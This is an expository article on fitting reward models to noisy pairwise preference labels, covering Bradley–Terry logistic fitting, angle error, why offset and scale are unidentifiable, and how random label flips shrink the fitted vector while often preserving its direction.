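# Recovering the direction of a hidden reward from noisy pairwise labels: what reward-model fitting can and cannot identify

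## How a reward model is fitted to pairwise choices

A reward model is a function that scores an AI system's response by estimating how good people would judge it to be. Developers build one when they want to train a system towards a quality that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a pleasant style. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual process. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences between pairs of responses, fit a reward model to those preferences, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Instead of making that final adjustment, they can generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Developers use reward models for the many tasks where a program cannot check the answer. Where a program can,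 as in much of mathematics, they can reward correct results directly.

If people's choices follow an underlying reward that nobody observes, the fitted model is useful to the extent that it matches that reward. The recorded choices are the only data available for fitting it. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, we can use statistics to work out fairly exactly how much of it we can recover from those choices.

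### Why people compare instead of scoring

People use rating scales differently, so the same score can mean different things from different people. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image aesthetics, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, and another did so in 81%. In a comparison, the same person judges both images, so how that person uses a scale has little effect on the choice. Rankings built from comparisons matched the group's consensus somewhat better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 depending on the rater, against 0.71 to 0.87 for rankings built from scores. Raters in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also worked faster when they made comparisons.

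Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the method into modern AI training with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. In some of these domains, people found it easier to compare clips than to score them, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

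According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), putting two responses side by side magnifies small differences in tone or style, and the resulting preferences can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce a circle except through random noise in the labels. Many annotators also mark how strongly they prefer a response, but developers usually keep only which one won, as Lambert notes. Meta included preference strength as an extra term when fitting Llama 2's reward models, then dropped the term for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank.

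### From a response to a probability

Take one prompt and two responses, A and B. A language model reads the prompt together with response A and produces a list of numbers, often its internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). This list is the feature vector, written φ(A). It is long: Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, give 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3. A linear layer, the reward head, then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

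r(A) = w · φ(A)

Response B goes through the same steps with the same weights. What remains is to connect two scores to a human choice, and for that nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a positive strength p and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Set each strength to the exponential of the score, divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)), and the formula becomes

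P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. Statisticians call a curve that turns a score difference into a probability a link function, and the logistic is one of several options. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change it.

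The margin of a pair is the difference in reward between its two responses. Because the same weights score both responses, the margin is w · φ(A) − w · φ(B) = w · x, where x = φ(A) − φ(B) is the feature difference. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) used the hidden states of a small language model to train one linear classifier on differences between responses and another on single responses. On new pairs, the classifiers picked the response that people preferred 61.5% and 60.8% of the time, respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

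From here on, we use an example in which only two features matter, clarity and correctness, and people's choices follow the hidden reward vector w* = (1, 3). If A is one unit clearer than B and equally correct, then x = (1, 0), the margin is 1, and A wins σ(1) ≈ 73% of comparisons. If A is one unit more correct and equally clear, the margin is 3 and A wins 95%. If A is two units clearer but one unit less correct, then x = (2, −1), the margin is 2 − 3 = −1, and A wins only 27%.

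### The loss, and why this is logistic regression

Fitting means choosing the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write every record so that x is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The model then gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(w · x). For independent records these probabilities multiply, so it is convenient to take logarithms, reverse the sign and average over the n records:

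L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(w · x) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−w · x))

Minimising L is logistic regression with feature differences as inputs, as Liu and colleagues point out. The regression has no intercept, because swapping the two responses must reverse the sign of the score.

Suppose someone picks the clearer but less correct response, so that x = (2, −1). Weights of (0, 0) give every choice a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. Weights of (1, 3) give this choice a probability of 27% and a loss of 1.31, whereas the opposite choice would have had a loss of 0.31. The negative gradient of a record's loss is (1 − σ(w · x))x, so each record moves the weights along its x in proportion to the probability of the opposite choice under the current weights. A record whose choice already has a probability near 1 therefore barely changes the weights.

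The fit settles where the pulls balance, which with enough data is at the hidden vector. For the trade-off pair, 27% of records favour the clearer response and each pulls with a force of 0.73, while the other 73% each pull the opposite way with a force of 0.27, so the two sides cancel. The same happens for every pair as long as the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. With fixed features the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so the fit cannot get stuck above the lowest point of the loss. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on the size of the weights, which guarantees that there is only one lowest point.

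### Direction and angle error

A fitted vector can miss w* in length, in direction or in both. Length has no effect on rankings. The vector (2, 6) puts every pair in the same order as (1, 3) and changes only the predicted probabilities, which rise from 73% and 95% to 88% and 99.8%. What fixes the order is the direction, the vector divided by its own length, which for (1, 3) is about (0.32, 0.95). The natural measure of a miss is therefore the angle error θ between the fitted vector ŵ and the hidden one:

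cos θ = (ŵ · w*) / (|ŵ| |w*|)

A fit of (1, 1), which weights clarity and correctness equally, has an angle error of 27 degrees, compared with 8 degrees for a fit of (1, 2).

If feature differences point equally often in every direction, the share of pairs that the fitted vector ranks wrongly is θ divided by 180 degrees, where θ is the angle between the fitted and true vectors. Vijaykumar and Lazar Reich (2022) prove this in a few lines in *Classification as Direction Recovery*. A vector w ranks a pair by the sign of w · x, where x is the pair's feature difference, so the length of x doesn't matter, and neither does any part of x outside the plane that contains the two vectors. In that plane, the line through the origin perpendicular to each vector separates the pairs it ranks one way from those it ranks the other way. These two lines cross at the angle θ, and the vectors disagree only about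 pairs in the two opposite wedges between them, which together take up 2θ of the full 360 degrees. The argument uses only this plane, so the result is the same for two features or 4,096.

By this rule, the (1, 1) fit ranks 15% of pairs wrongly and the (1, 2) fit ranks 4.5% wrongly. A vector at right angles to the hidden one ranks half of them wrongly. When pairs vary more in some directions than in others, the rule uses the angle measured after a rescaling that makes the spread equal in all directions. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) gives the result for a broad class of such distributions.

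Most wrongly ranked pairs have a small margin under the hidden reward. Under the (1, 1) fit, they are the pairs in which one response's advantage in clarity is between one and three times its deficit in correctness, so the hidden reward favours the other response. Misranked pairs account for (1 − cos θ)/2 of the total size of the margins across all pairs. For the (1, 1) fit, this is about 5%, though they make up 15% of the pairs. Vijaykumar and Lazar Reich find the same dependence on 1 − cos θ, which is roughly proportional to θ² for small angles. Halving a small angle error therefore halves the number of misranked pairs and quarters their total margin. This average can mislead, though, if someone using the reward model seeks out the very responses it gets wrong.

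### Two meanings of noise

"Noisy labels" can refer to randomness in the choice itself or to labels reversed after the choice. What a fit recovers depends a good deal on which kind of noise the labels contain.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that choices are partly random. In the example, a response that is one unit more correct loses 5% of its comparisons even when every choice is recorded correctly, because people waver or attend to different things on different days. This randomness shrinks as the margin grows, and at a margin of 10 the worse response wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons. Because choices are random, even a perfect reward model disagrees with many labels. Kirin's 61.5% is agreement with human choices, and converting it into an angle error requires knowing how random those choices were.

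Reversed labels are another matter. An annotator presses the wrong button, or a script swaps two columns. If this happens with a fixed probability η, the flip rate, then the label favours A with probability

η + (1 − 2η) σ(w* · x)

and that no longer approaches 0 or 1 however large the margin. Christiano and colleagues allowed for something similar. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, on the grounds that human error does not vanish when the difference becomes extreme. A random answer is wrong half the time, so their assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%. The correctness advantage in the example would then win 91% of recorded comparisons instead of 95%, and a margin of 10 would lose one in 20.

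The plain loss above has no term for flips, so flipped labels change the fitted weights. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show what a fit converges to when the labels violate the Bradley–Terry model for this or any other reason. With unlimited data, it converges to the model in the chosen family whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure for probability distributions) averaged over the pairs that people compared. That model may not be the one whose weights are closest in angle to those of the hidden reward.

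### What the linear model covers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes a linear true reward because many reward models end in a weighted sum of features. Some developers train only this final step, called the head. Li and colleagues fitted a head with the Bradley–Terry loss on a frozen vision-language model, one whose own parameters stay fixed. The smallest version had 2,048 weights, and the largest beat OpenAI's GPT-4o by 6.6 points on one benchmark for judging responses about images. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) fits linear rewards to feature differences after compressing them to 20 dimensions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) predicts people's judgments using a linear reward on a frozen encoder.

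Linear heads are also used with other kinds of labels. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first adapts a language model with the Bradley–Terry loss, then freezes it and fits five linear heads to scores from two larger models. The heads cover accuracy, clarity and three other qualities. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a linear head on a 1.7-billion-parameter model supplies the reward for training another model.

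In the standard recipe, however, training changes the language model as well as the head, so the features change while the weights on them are being fitted. This leaves no fixed space in which to measure an angle from w*. When Li and colleagues unfroze their model and trained it on the same 15,000 curated pairs, accuracy rose by 11 points, to 61%. Even with frozen features, a nonlinear function can be more accurate than a weighted sum. Kirin got 64.9% from a small nonlinear network and 61.5% from the linear classifier, though about one point of the gap was due to a difference in their inputs.

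Part of the linear theory still applies when the whole model is trained. If training reached a minimum of the loss, changing the head alone could not lower the loss further, so the final head would be the logistic fit on the final features. This holds only approximately in practice, because developers usually stop after a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

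## Why the offset and the scale cannot be recovered

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it. The offset and scale of a hidden reward are not identifiable from pairwise choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards divided by the scale of the annotator's noise. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the difference unchanged, and multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same positive factor leaves the ratio unchanged.

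### A constant added to every reward

A constant b added to every reward cancels in the margin, because (r(A) + b) − (r(B) + b) = r(A) − r(B), so the loss on every record is unchanged. A reward model that scores two responses at 4 and 1 and another that adds 100 to every reward, scoring them at 104 and 101, both predict that the better response wins 95% of the time, and no set of comparisons can distinguish the two models.

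In most preference data both responses answer the same prompt, so a constant that varies from prompt to prompt also cancels. One prompt might be an easy question that every answer handles well, and another a request so vague that every answer is poor. Comparisons within each prompt show which answer is better, but not whether the worst answer to the easy question is better than the best answer to the vague request.

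*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example in which an operator keeps or replaces an engine, and the engine's mileage corresponds to the prompt. The true reward for keeping the engine is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and the true reward for replacing it is −0.5 at either. Rawat recovers the rewards with the formula behind direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The recovered rewards for keeping and replacing are 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. Keeping the engine is still better by 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage, so every preference probability is right. But the recovered reward for keeping it is slightly higher at high mileage than at low mileage, which reverses the true order.

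In the linear model, the offset appears as a weight that the data cannot determine. Suppose that one feature is the length of the prompt. Both responses in a pair share it, so the feature difference x is zero in that position, and no record affects the weight. The weight keeps its initial value, or goes to zero if the developers penalise large weights, and neither value is evidence about the reward. Liu and colleagues give the general rule that comparisons identify only those directions of the weight vector that affect reward differences. They advise developers to fix the rest by convention, or to use the model only for the comparisons and rankings it implies.

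### Domains that nobody compares

The same argument applies to whole groups of prompts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) restates the known result that the Bradley–Terry model determines the rewards of a fixed list of items up to one shared constant, provided that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If the list splits into groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own constant.

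Their example is a dataset in which people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with a program. Adding 10 to the reward of every poem changes no choice probability in such data, so the level of poem rewards relative to code rewards is undetermined. In principle, having enough people compare one poem with one program would determine it. If 73% preferred the poem, its reward would be 1 higher than the program's, and the differences within each domain would then determine how all the other poems and programs compare.

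A reward model with features still outputs a number for the difference between a poem and a program. Part of that number comes from features such as clarity, which can differ between two poems or between two programs. The data support the weights on these features if clarity is worth the same in a poem as in a program. The rest comes from features that separate poems from programs, and the data provide no evidence about their weights. In ordinary preference data, each prompt is a small domain, like poems or programs in this example. Anyone who compares scores across prompts is assuming that no prompt adds its own constant to the reward.

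### Reward and noise can grow together

To see what happens to the scale, it helps to say where the noise enters. The Bradley–Terry model follows if a person perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) set out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, the errors must come from a standard Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve. Now let the errors be τ times as large. The probability of choosing A becomes

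P(A beats B) = σ((w* · x) / τ)

and the reward vector and the noise appear only as the ratio w*/τ. Doubling both leaves the ratio alone. In the running example, annotators with rewards (2, 6) and noise 2 choose each response exactly as often as annotators with rewards (1, 3) and noise 1, on every pair.

The modeller has to pick one member of this family by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models from pairwise choices, requires nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so a weight-to-noise ratio of (1, 3) gives weights of (0.25, 0.75) and noise of 0.25. Requiring a weight vector of length 1 instead gives weights of about (0.32, 0.95) and noise of about 0.32. The plain Bradley–Terry model sets the noise to 1, which leaves the weights at (1, 3). All three weight vectors have the same direction and, with their noise levels, predict the same choices.

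The noise may also differ between prompts, for instance because some answers are harder to judge. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a model that gives each prompt its own scale. The model subtracts a fixed amount, in raw reward units, from each reward difference and divides the result by the prompt's scale. The comparison scores determine that scale only if at least one loop of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C and C with A, has fixed amounts that do not cancel. If the amounts are all zero, as in the plain Bradley–Terry model, multiplying the scale and the reward differences by the same positive number leaves every score unchanged, so the sizes of reward differences cannot be compared between prompts.

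### What the fitted length measures

Fang and colleagues write that the Bradley–Terry reward is identifiable up to an additive constant, which seems to mean that its scale is identifiable too. This is consistent with the derivation above, because they take the noise as given. Once the noise is set to 1 by convention, the choices determine the length of the vector. If a clearer response wins 73% of the time, its log-odds are log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, so the weight on clarity is about 1. If a more correct response wins 95% of the time, its log-odds, and so the weight on correctness, are about 3.

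These weights are in units of the annotators' noise, so the length of the fitted vector, √10 ≈ 3.2, is a signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose a hurried group of annotators has the same rewards as before, (1, 3), but twice the noise. They choose the clearer response 62% of the time and the more correct one 82% of the time, and the logistic fit converges to (0.5, 1.5). A group with the original noise that cared half as much about quality would produce identical data, so a developer cannot infer from the shorter vector that the hurried group cares less.

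Disagreement between annotators shortens the vector in the same way. When annotators split over a pair, a Bradley–Terry model can represent the split only by shrinking the margin, as Fang and colleagues point out. It cannot represent strong, opposing preferences over the same pair.

The ratio also affects how hard it is to learn from the choices. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a lower bound for learning from a limited number of comparisons. With Bradley–Terry labels, the bound depends on the noise divided by the spread of the true rewards.

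The convention covers the shape of the noise as well as its size. If the developers replaced the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, win rates of 73% and 95% would give weights of about (0.62, 1.67). The weight vector would have length 1.8 instead of 3.2, but its direction would change by less than two degrees. Lengths from models with different link functions are therefore not comparable, even when the models are fitted to the same records.

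Having several annotators judge the same pairs adds some information. If one chooses the more correct response 95% of the time and another 82%, their log-odds are about 3 and 1.5, so relative to the same reward the second is twice as noisy. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert of unknown reliability a trust parameter, which multiplies the reward difference. It proves that the choices determine the reward up to an added constant and a multiplier, with a matching change to all the trust parameters. The multiplier can be negative, because an expert who reliably picks the worse response has negative trust. Honest experts with rewards (1, 3) and contrary experts with rewards (−1, −3) would make the same choices. The assumption that annotators tend to choose what they think is better rules out the reversed vector, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model makes that assumption from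 the start.

### When the model also learns the noise

Some developers want a reward model to distinguish a pair that everyone finds nearly equal from a pair that divides people. A Gaussian reward model attempts this by predicting two numbers for each response, a mean reward r and a spread s. In the version that Fang and colleagues use, two linear heads read the same features. The probability of choosing A is

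P(A beats B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shape much like the logistic one. Fang and colleagues prove that two changes leave this probability the same. Adding a constant to every mean cancels in the numerator, as before. Multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number cancels between the numerator and the denominator. With means of 3 and 1 and spreads of 1, response A wins 92% of the time, and it does so again with means of 6 and 2 and spreads of 2.

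The Bradley–Terry model avoids this second ambiguity only because it fixes the noise scale in advance. A model that also learns the spread has no fixed unit for the mean, so the labels can determine mean differences and spreads only relative to each other.

Pairwise labels may leave more than the offset and the scale undetermined if each response has its own mean and spread, unconnected to any features. Two responses then have four unknowns. Fixing the offset and the scale by convention removes two, which leaves two unknowns and a single probability to determine them. Four is the smallest number of responses that gives as many pairs as unknowns, with six of each after the conventions. Preference datasets often have two responses per prompt, so a Gaussian model fitted to them depends on shared features to supply the missing constraints. Fang and colleagues instead add coarse quality labels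 on single responses, which restore both the offset and the scale.

### Labels without noise

Cleaner labels make the scale harder to recover. If the better response wins every time, each label gives only the sign of w* · x, which stays the same when w* is multiplied by any positive number. There is no longer any noise to measure the reward against, and in a logistic fit to such labels, the length of the fitted vector grows without limit.

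Clean labels can also carry less information about the direction than noisy ones. In the running example, one response is clearer in the first pair, one is more correct in the second, and one is two units clearer but one unit less correct in the third. If the better response always wins, the labels fit any vector whose clarity weight is positive and whose correctness weight is more than twice as large. Both (1, 2.1) and (1, 100) fit, and the possible directions span about 27 degrees. With Bradley–Terry noise, the win rates on the first two pairs are enough to determine (1, 3). Clean labels on pairs whose differences cover every direction would eventually determine the vector's direction too, but not its length.

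*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general account of such ambiguities. It treats a source of data as a function that turns a reward into data, such as a table of choice probabilities. Rewards that produce the same data form a class, and no amount of that data can separate the members of a class. A use of the reward is also treated as a function, for example one that turns a reward into the best course of action. The data are sufficient for a use if rewards in the same class always lead to the same result. Pairwise labels are sufficient for ranking the answers to a single prompt, whatever the offset and the scale, but they may not be sufficient for adding up rewards of unknown offset over different prompts.

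Their theorems are about tasks with many steps, in which people compare whole runs, or trajectories, by their total reward. With Bradley–Terry noise of known size, comparisons of complete trajectories fix the totals up to one shared constant, and leave some freedom in how the reward is spread over the steps. If people can compare fragments of any length, even that constant becomes identifiable, because an empty fragment has a total of zero. The reward of a single step is then

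R = τ log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that people prefer the step to nothing. The formula gives an exact reward only to someone who already knows τ. Without the noise level, the scale is as uncertain as before.

Noiseless comparisons of the same fragments determine strictly less about the reward. They never determine its scale, and in some tasks they also stay the same under any change to the step rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but noiseless comparisons of fragments sometimes are not. They caution that this advantage depends heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. With many other kinds of noise, the comparisons give no information about the size of a reward difference.

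### Flipped labels or a shorter vector

Flipped labels make the fitted length harder still to interpret. Let g be the gap between two responses along the hidden direction, and let β be the signal strength, so that the margin in units of noise is βg. In these terms, the earlier formula for flipped labels gives the better response a win rate of

P = η + (1 − 2η) σ(βg)

When βg is small, σ(βg) is close to 1/2 + βg/4, and the probability is close to

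1/2 + (1 − 2η)βg/4

Here the flip rate η and the signal strength β appear only as the product (1 − 2η)β. This product is 3 for a signal strength of 3 without flips, and also for a signal strength of 5 with 20% flips. The table shows how often the better response wins in each case, and roughly how many labels at that gap are needed for the difference to reach two standard errors.

| Gap g | β = 3, no flips | β = 5, 20% flips | Labels needed |
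|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 57.3% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.3 | 71.1% | 69.1% | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 75.4% | 190 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 79.6% | 26 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 80.0% | 16 |

The two explanations predict nearly the same win rates at small gaps, but they differ at large gaps, where a 20% flip rate caps the win rate at 80%. Estimating the flip rate therefore requires pairs with large gaps.

Whether a gap counts as large depends on β. If the values of β were 0.3 and 0.5 instead of 3 and 5, a gap of 1 would give the same 57.4% and 57.3% as a gap of 0.1 does in the table. When the signal is this weak, only the product can be estimated in practice. Christiano and colleagues did not face this problem in their experiments because they assumed an error rate instead of estimating one.

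Pairs with large reward gaps can distinguish flipped labels from annotator uncertainty only if the link function is known. The curve 0.2 + 0.6σ(5g) rises from 20% to 80% as the gap g increases. It describes logistic choices with a fifth of the labels flipped, but it could also be the link function of annotators whose labels are all recorded correctly and who stay unsure even about lopsided pairs. Both explanations give every pair the same probability, so more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Assuming that the link function is logistic rules out the second explanation.

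*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that much more than the offset and scale can be lost when the noise differs from pair to pair. In its model, an attention factor multiplies the reward difference of each pair, and a default shifts the log-odds towards one response regardless of the rewards. For any candidate reward and any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, some set of defaults reproduces the probabilities exactly. Without defaults, a candidate reward still fits if it is higher for the majority's choice in every pair.

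In the running example, the vector (1, 1) gives both the clarity pair and the correctness pair a margin of 1, which attention factors of 1 and 3 turn into the observed log-odds of 1 and 3. The trade-off pair has log-odds of −1, but (1, 1) gives it a margin of +1. Attention alone cannot explain this difference, but a default of −2 can. The vector (1, 1) then fits all three pairs perfectly, even though it is 27 degrees from the truth. A larger reward model or more choices would not expose the error, because the fitted probabilities match the true ones. Recovering even the direction requires restricting how the noise may vary, for example with the Bradley–Terry assumption that it is equal for every pair.

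## Label errors unrelated to the features: the reward shrinks and the direction can survive

When choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic fit recovers the hidden reward vector with enough data. Random label reversals violate this model because the recorded win rates no longer follow a logistic curve. A classical result in statistics shows that the fitted vector can still point in the right direction, although it becomes shorter. Whether it does depends on how the feature differences are distributed, and trained reward models follow the result only partly.

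### When the Bradley–Terry model is right

Take a pair in which response A wins with true probability p, and let q be the probability that the fitted model gives to that win. Averaged over many labels, the loss on this pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p, q)

H(p) is the entropy of the label, which measures how unpredictable the choice is and does not depend on the weights. KL(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the whole loss splits into these two parts, so the fit converges to the closest probabilities that its family of models allows.

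In the running example, the hidden vector is (1, 3), and the label for the trade-off pair with x = (2, −1) has a 27% chance of favouring the clearer response. Weights of (1, 3) give this pair an average loss of 0.58, which is the entropy of the label. Weights of (1, 1) predict 73% and raise the loss to 1.04. Weights of (2, 6) have the right direction but predict 12%, which gives a loss of 0.66. The loss therefore penalises a wrong length as well as a wrong direction.

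Pukdee and colleagues show that if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the family of rewards being fitted contains the true reward, every minimizer of the expected loss reproduces the true probabilities for almost every compared pair. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities imply equal margins, and w · x = w* · x for each of those pairs. If the feature differences also span the feature space, the logistic fit converges to the hidden vector as the number of labels grows.

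Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove a similar result for a neural network that reads fixed features. If the true reward is smooth enough and training gets the loss close enough to its minimum, the network's reward differences converge to the true ones. The error in a reward difference is roughly the error in the win probability p divided by p(1 − p), so the same error in probability produces about five times as much error in the reward difference at a 95% win rate as at 50%. They therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

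### Random flips change the link function

A preference dataset can contain many wrong labels without anyone noticing. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the release. Annotators may not catch such errors either. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then, on four of their 20 trials, showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to report 91% of the swaps and often justified the choice they had not made.

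The simplest model of such errors reverses each label with the same probability η, whatever the pair. As described earlier, the recorded win rate of A is then

G(w* · x) = η + (1 − 2η) σ(w* · x)

This curve levels off before it reaches 0 or 1, so no weight vector can make the logistic curve match it at every margin. The fit can only approximate it, and the approximation could give some features too much weight relative to others.

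### Why the direction can survive

When feature differences are Gaussian, the compromise affects every feature equally. David Brillinger published a result of this kind in 1982, and Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan published a more general one in 1989. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) applies both to preference labels with random flips. The proof takes only a few lines.

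List the two responses of each pair in random order, and let y be 1 if the label favours A and 0 if it favours B. At the minimum of the expected loss the gradient is zero, which gives the moment equation

E[σ(w · x) x] = E[y x] = E[G(w* · x) x]

where E is the average over pairs and labels. Now suppose that x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Stein's identity, which follows from integration by parts, turns an average involving x into an average slope. For any smooth function f,

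E[f(x) x] = Σ E[∇f(x)]

The slope of σ(w · x) with respect to x is σ′(w · x) w, and the slope of G(w* · x) is G′(w* · x) w*. Applying the identity to both sides of the moment equation gives

Σ E[σ′(w · x)] w = Σ E[G′(w* · x)] w*

Provided that the features vary in every direction, Σ has an inverse and cancels:

w = ( E[G′(w* · x)] / E[σ′(w · x)] ) w*

The fraction is a single number, and it is positive because both curves slope upwards when fewer than half of the labels are flipped. The fitted vector is therefore a positive multiple of the hidden one, so its angle error is zero.

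The proof doesn't use the exact shape of G, so a developer can fit a logistic model to annotators whose choices follow the cumulative normal curve, or some other rising curve, and still recover the direction. The length of the estimate depends on the curve. In *Posterior Accuracy and Calibration Under Misspecification in Bayesian Generalized Linear Models*, Scholz and Bürkner (2023) note that the constant factor in Li and Duan's result is unknown in practice, which makes the result's practical implications less clear.

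A second argument replaces the Gaussian assumption with the assumption that the feature difference x is equally likely to point in any direction. Any candidate vector can be split into a part along w* and a part v at right angles to it. The label depends only on w* · x. Among pairs with the same w* · x, v · x is positive as often as it is negative, so it adds noise to the score without helping to predict the label. For any convex loss, this noise can only raise the average, so the best vector has no part at right angles to w*. Rescaling the features extends the argument to distributions whose contours are ellipses.

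### How much shorter the vector becomes

The middle column of the table below shows the equation's solutions for the running example, with independent Gaussian features of unit variance. A flip rate of 20% shrinks (1, 3) to (0.32, 0.97), about a third of its original length. The right-hand columns show a different set of pairs, discussed later.

| Flip rate | Fit with Gaussian pairs | Fit with one-feature pairs | Angle error with one-feature pairs |
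|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1.00, 3.00) | (1.00, 3.00) | 0° |
| 10% | (0.53, 1.58) | (0.78, 1.83) | 4.5° |
| 20% | (0.32, 0.97) | (0.57, 1.22) | 6.6° |
| 30% | (0.19, 0.57) | (0.37, 0.76) | 7.8° |
| 40% | (0.09, 0.27) | (0.19, 0.37) | 8.4° |

Label errors here shrink the fitted vector to less than 1 − 2η = 0.6 of its error-free length. A long vector gives near-certain predictions for pairs with large margins, and the fifth of those labels that now contradict the predictions add a large loss. Shortening the vector reduces this loss by making every prediction less confident. When the signal is weak, few pairs have large margins, and the length falls to about 0.6 of its error-free value.

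The shorter vector gives poor probabilities but still ranks every pair correctly. For a response that is one unit more correct, (0.32, 0.97) predicts a win rate of 72%, while the recorded rate is 77% and the rate before flipping was 95%.

Luo and colleagues simulated linear rewards with random label flips at rates of 10% to 40%. A plain logistic fit missed the hidden vector by 63% of its length on average, and a loss that corrects for the flip rate reduced the miss to 41%. Both fits had the same average angle error of 22 degrees (0.383 radians), so the correction improved the length but not the direction. With the flips undone, the angle error was about 9 degrees. Even when the fit would converge to the right direction with unlimited data, random flips increase the sampling error in the direction, so the fit needs more comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

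Luo and colleagues also explain why length and direction respond so differently when the signal is strong. Before any flips, the labels of lopsided pairs are almost always right, however strong the signal is, so they give information about the direction but almost none about the length. Information about the length comes from close calls, where annotators sometimes pick the worse response. A flipped label on a close call looks the same as one of those choices, so flips there make the signal appear weaker than it is.

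### Averaging the differences

A much simpler estimator, the mean feature vector of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones, also recovers the direction. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, trace this linear estimator to Brillinger's 1982 paper. Stein's identity again shows that for independent Gaussian features of unit variance, the difference in means points along w*, as long as the average slope of the choice curve is not zero.

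In the running example, the average converges to (0.22, 0.66) without flips and to (0.13, 0.40) with 20% flips. The second vector is 0.6 times the first. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its record's contribution to the average, so random flips at a constant rate η multiply the expected average by 1 − 2η for any distribution of pairs. When η < 1/2, these flips do not change the estimator's direction, although that direction may already be wrong without them.

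Correlated features are one reason the average might point away from w*. If clearer responses also tend to be more correct, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two feature differences, the average points along Σw* = (2.5, 3.5) instead of (1, 3), an error of 17 degrees. The average gives clarity too much weight because some clearer responses win by being more correct. Multiplying the average by the inverse of Σ removes the error, and estimating Σ requires no labels. The logistic fit makes this adjustment automatically, which is why Σ cancelled in the proof.

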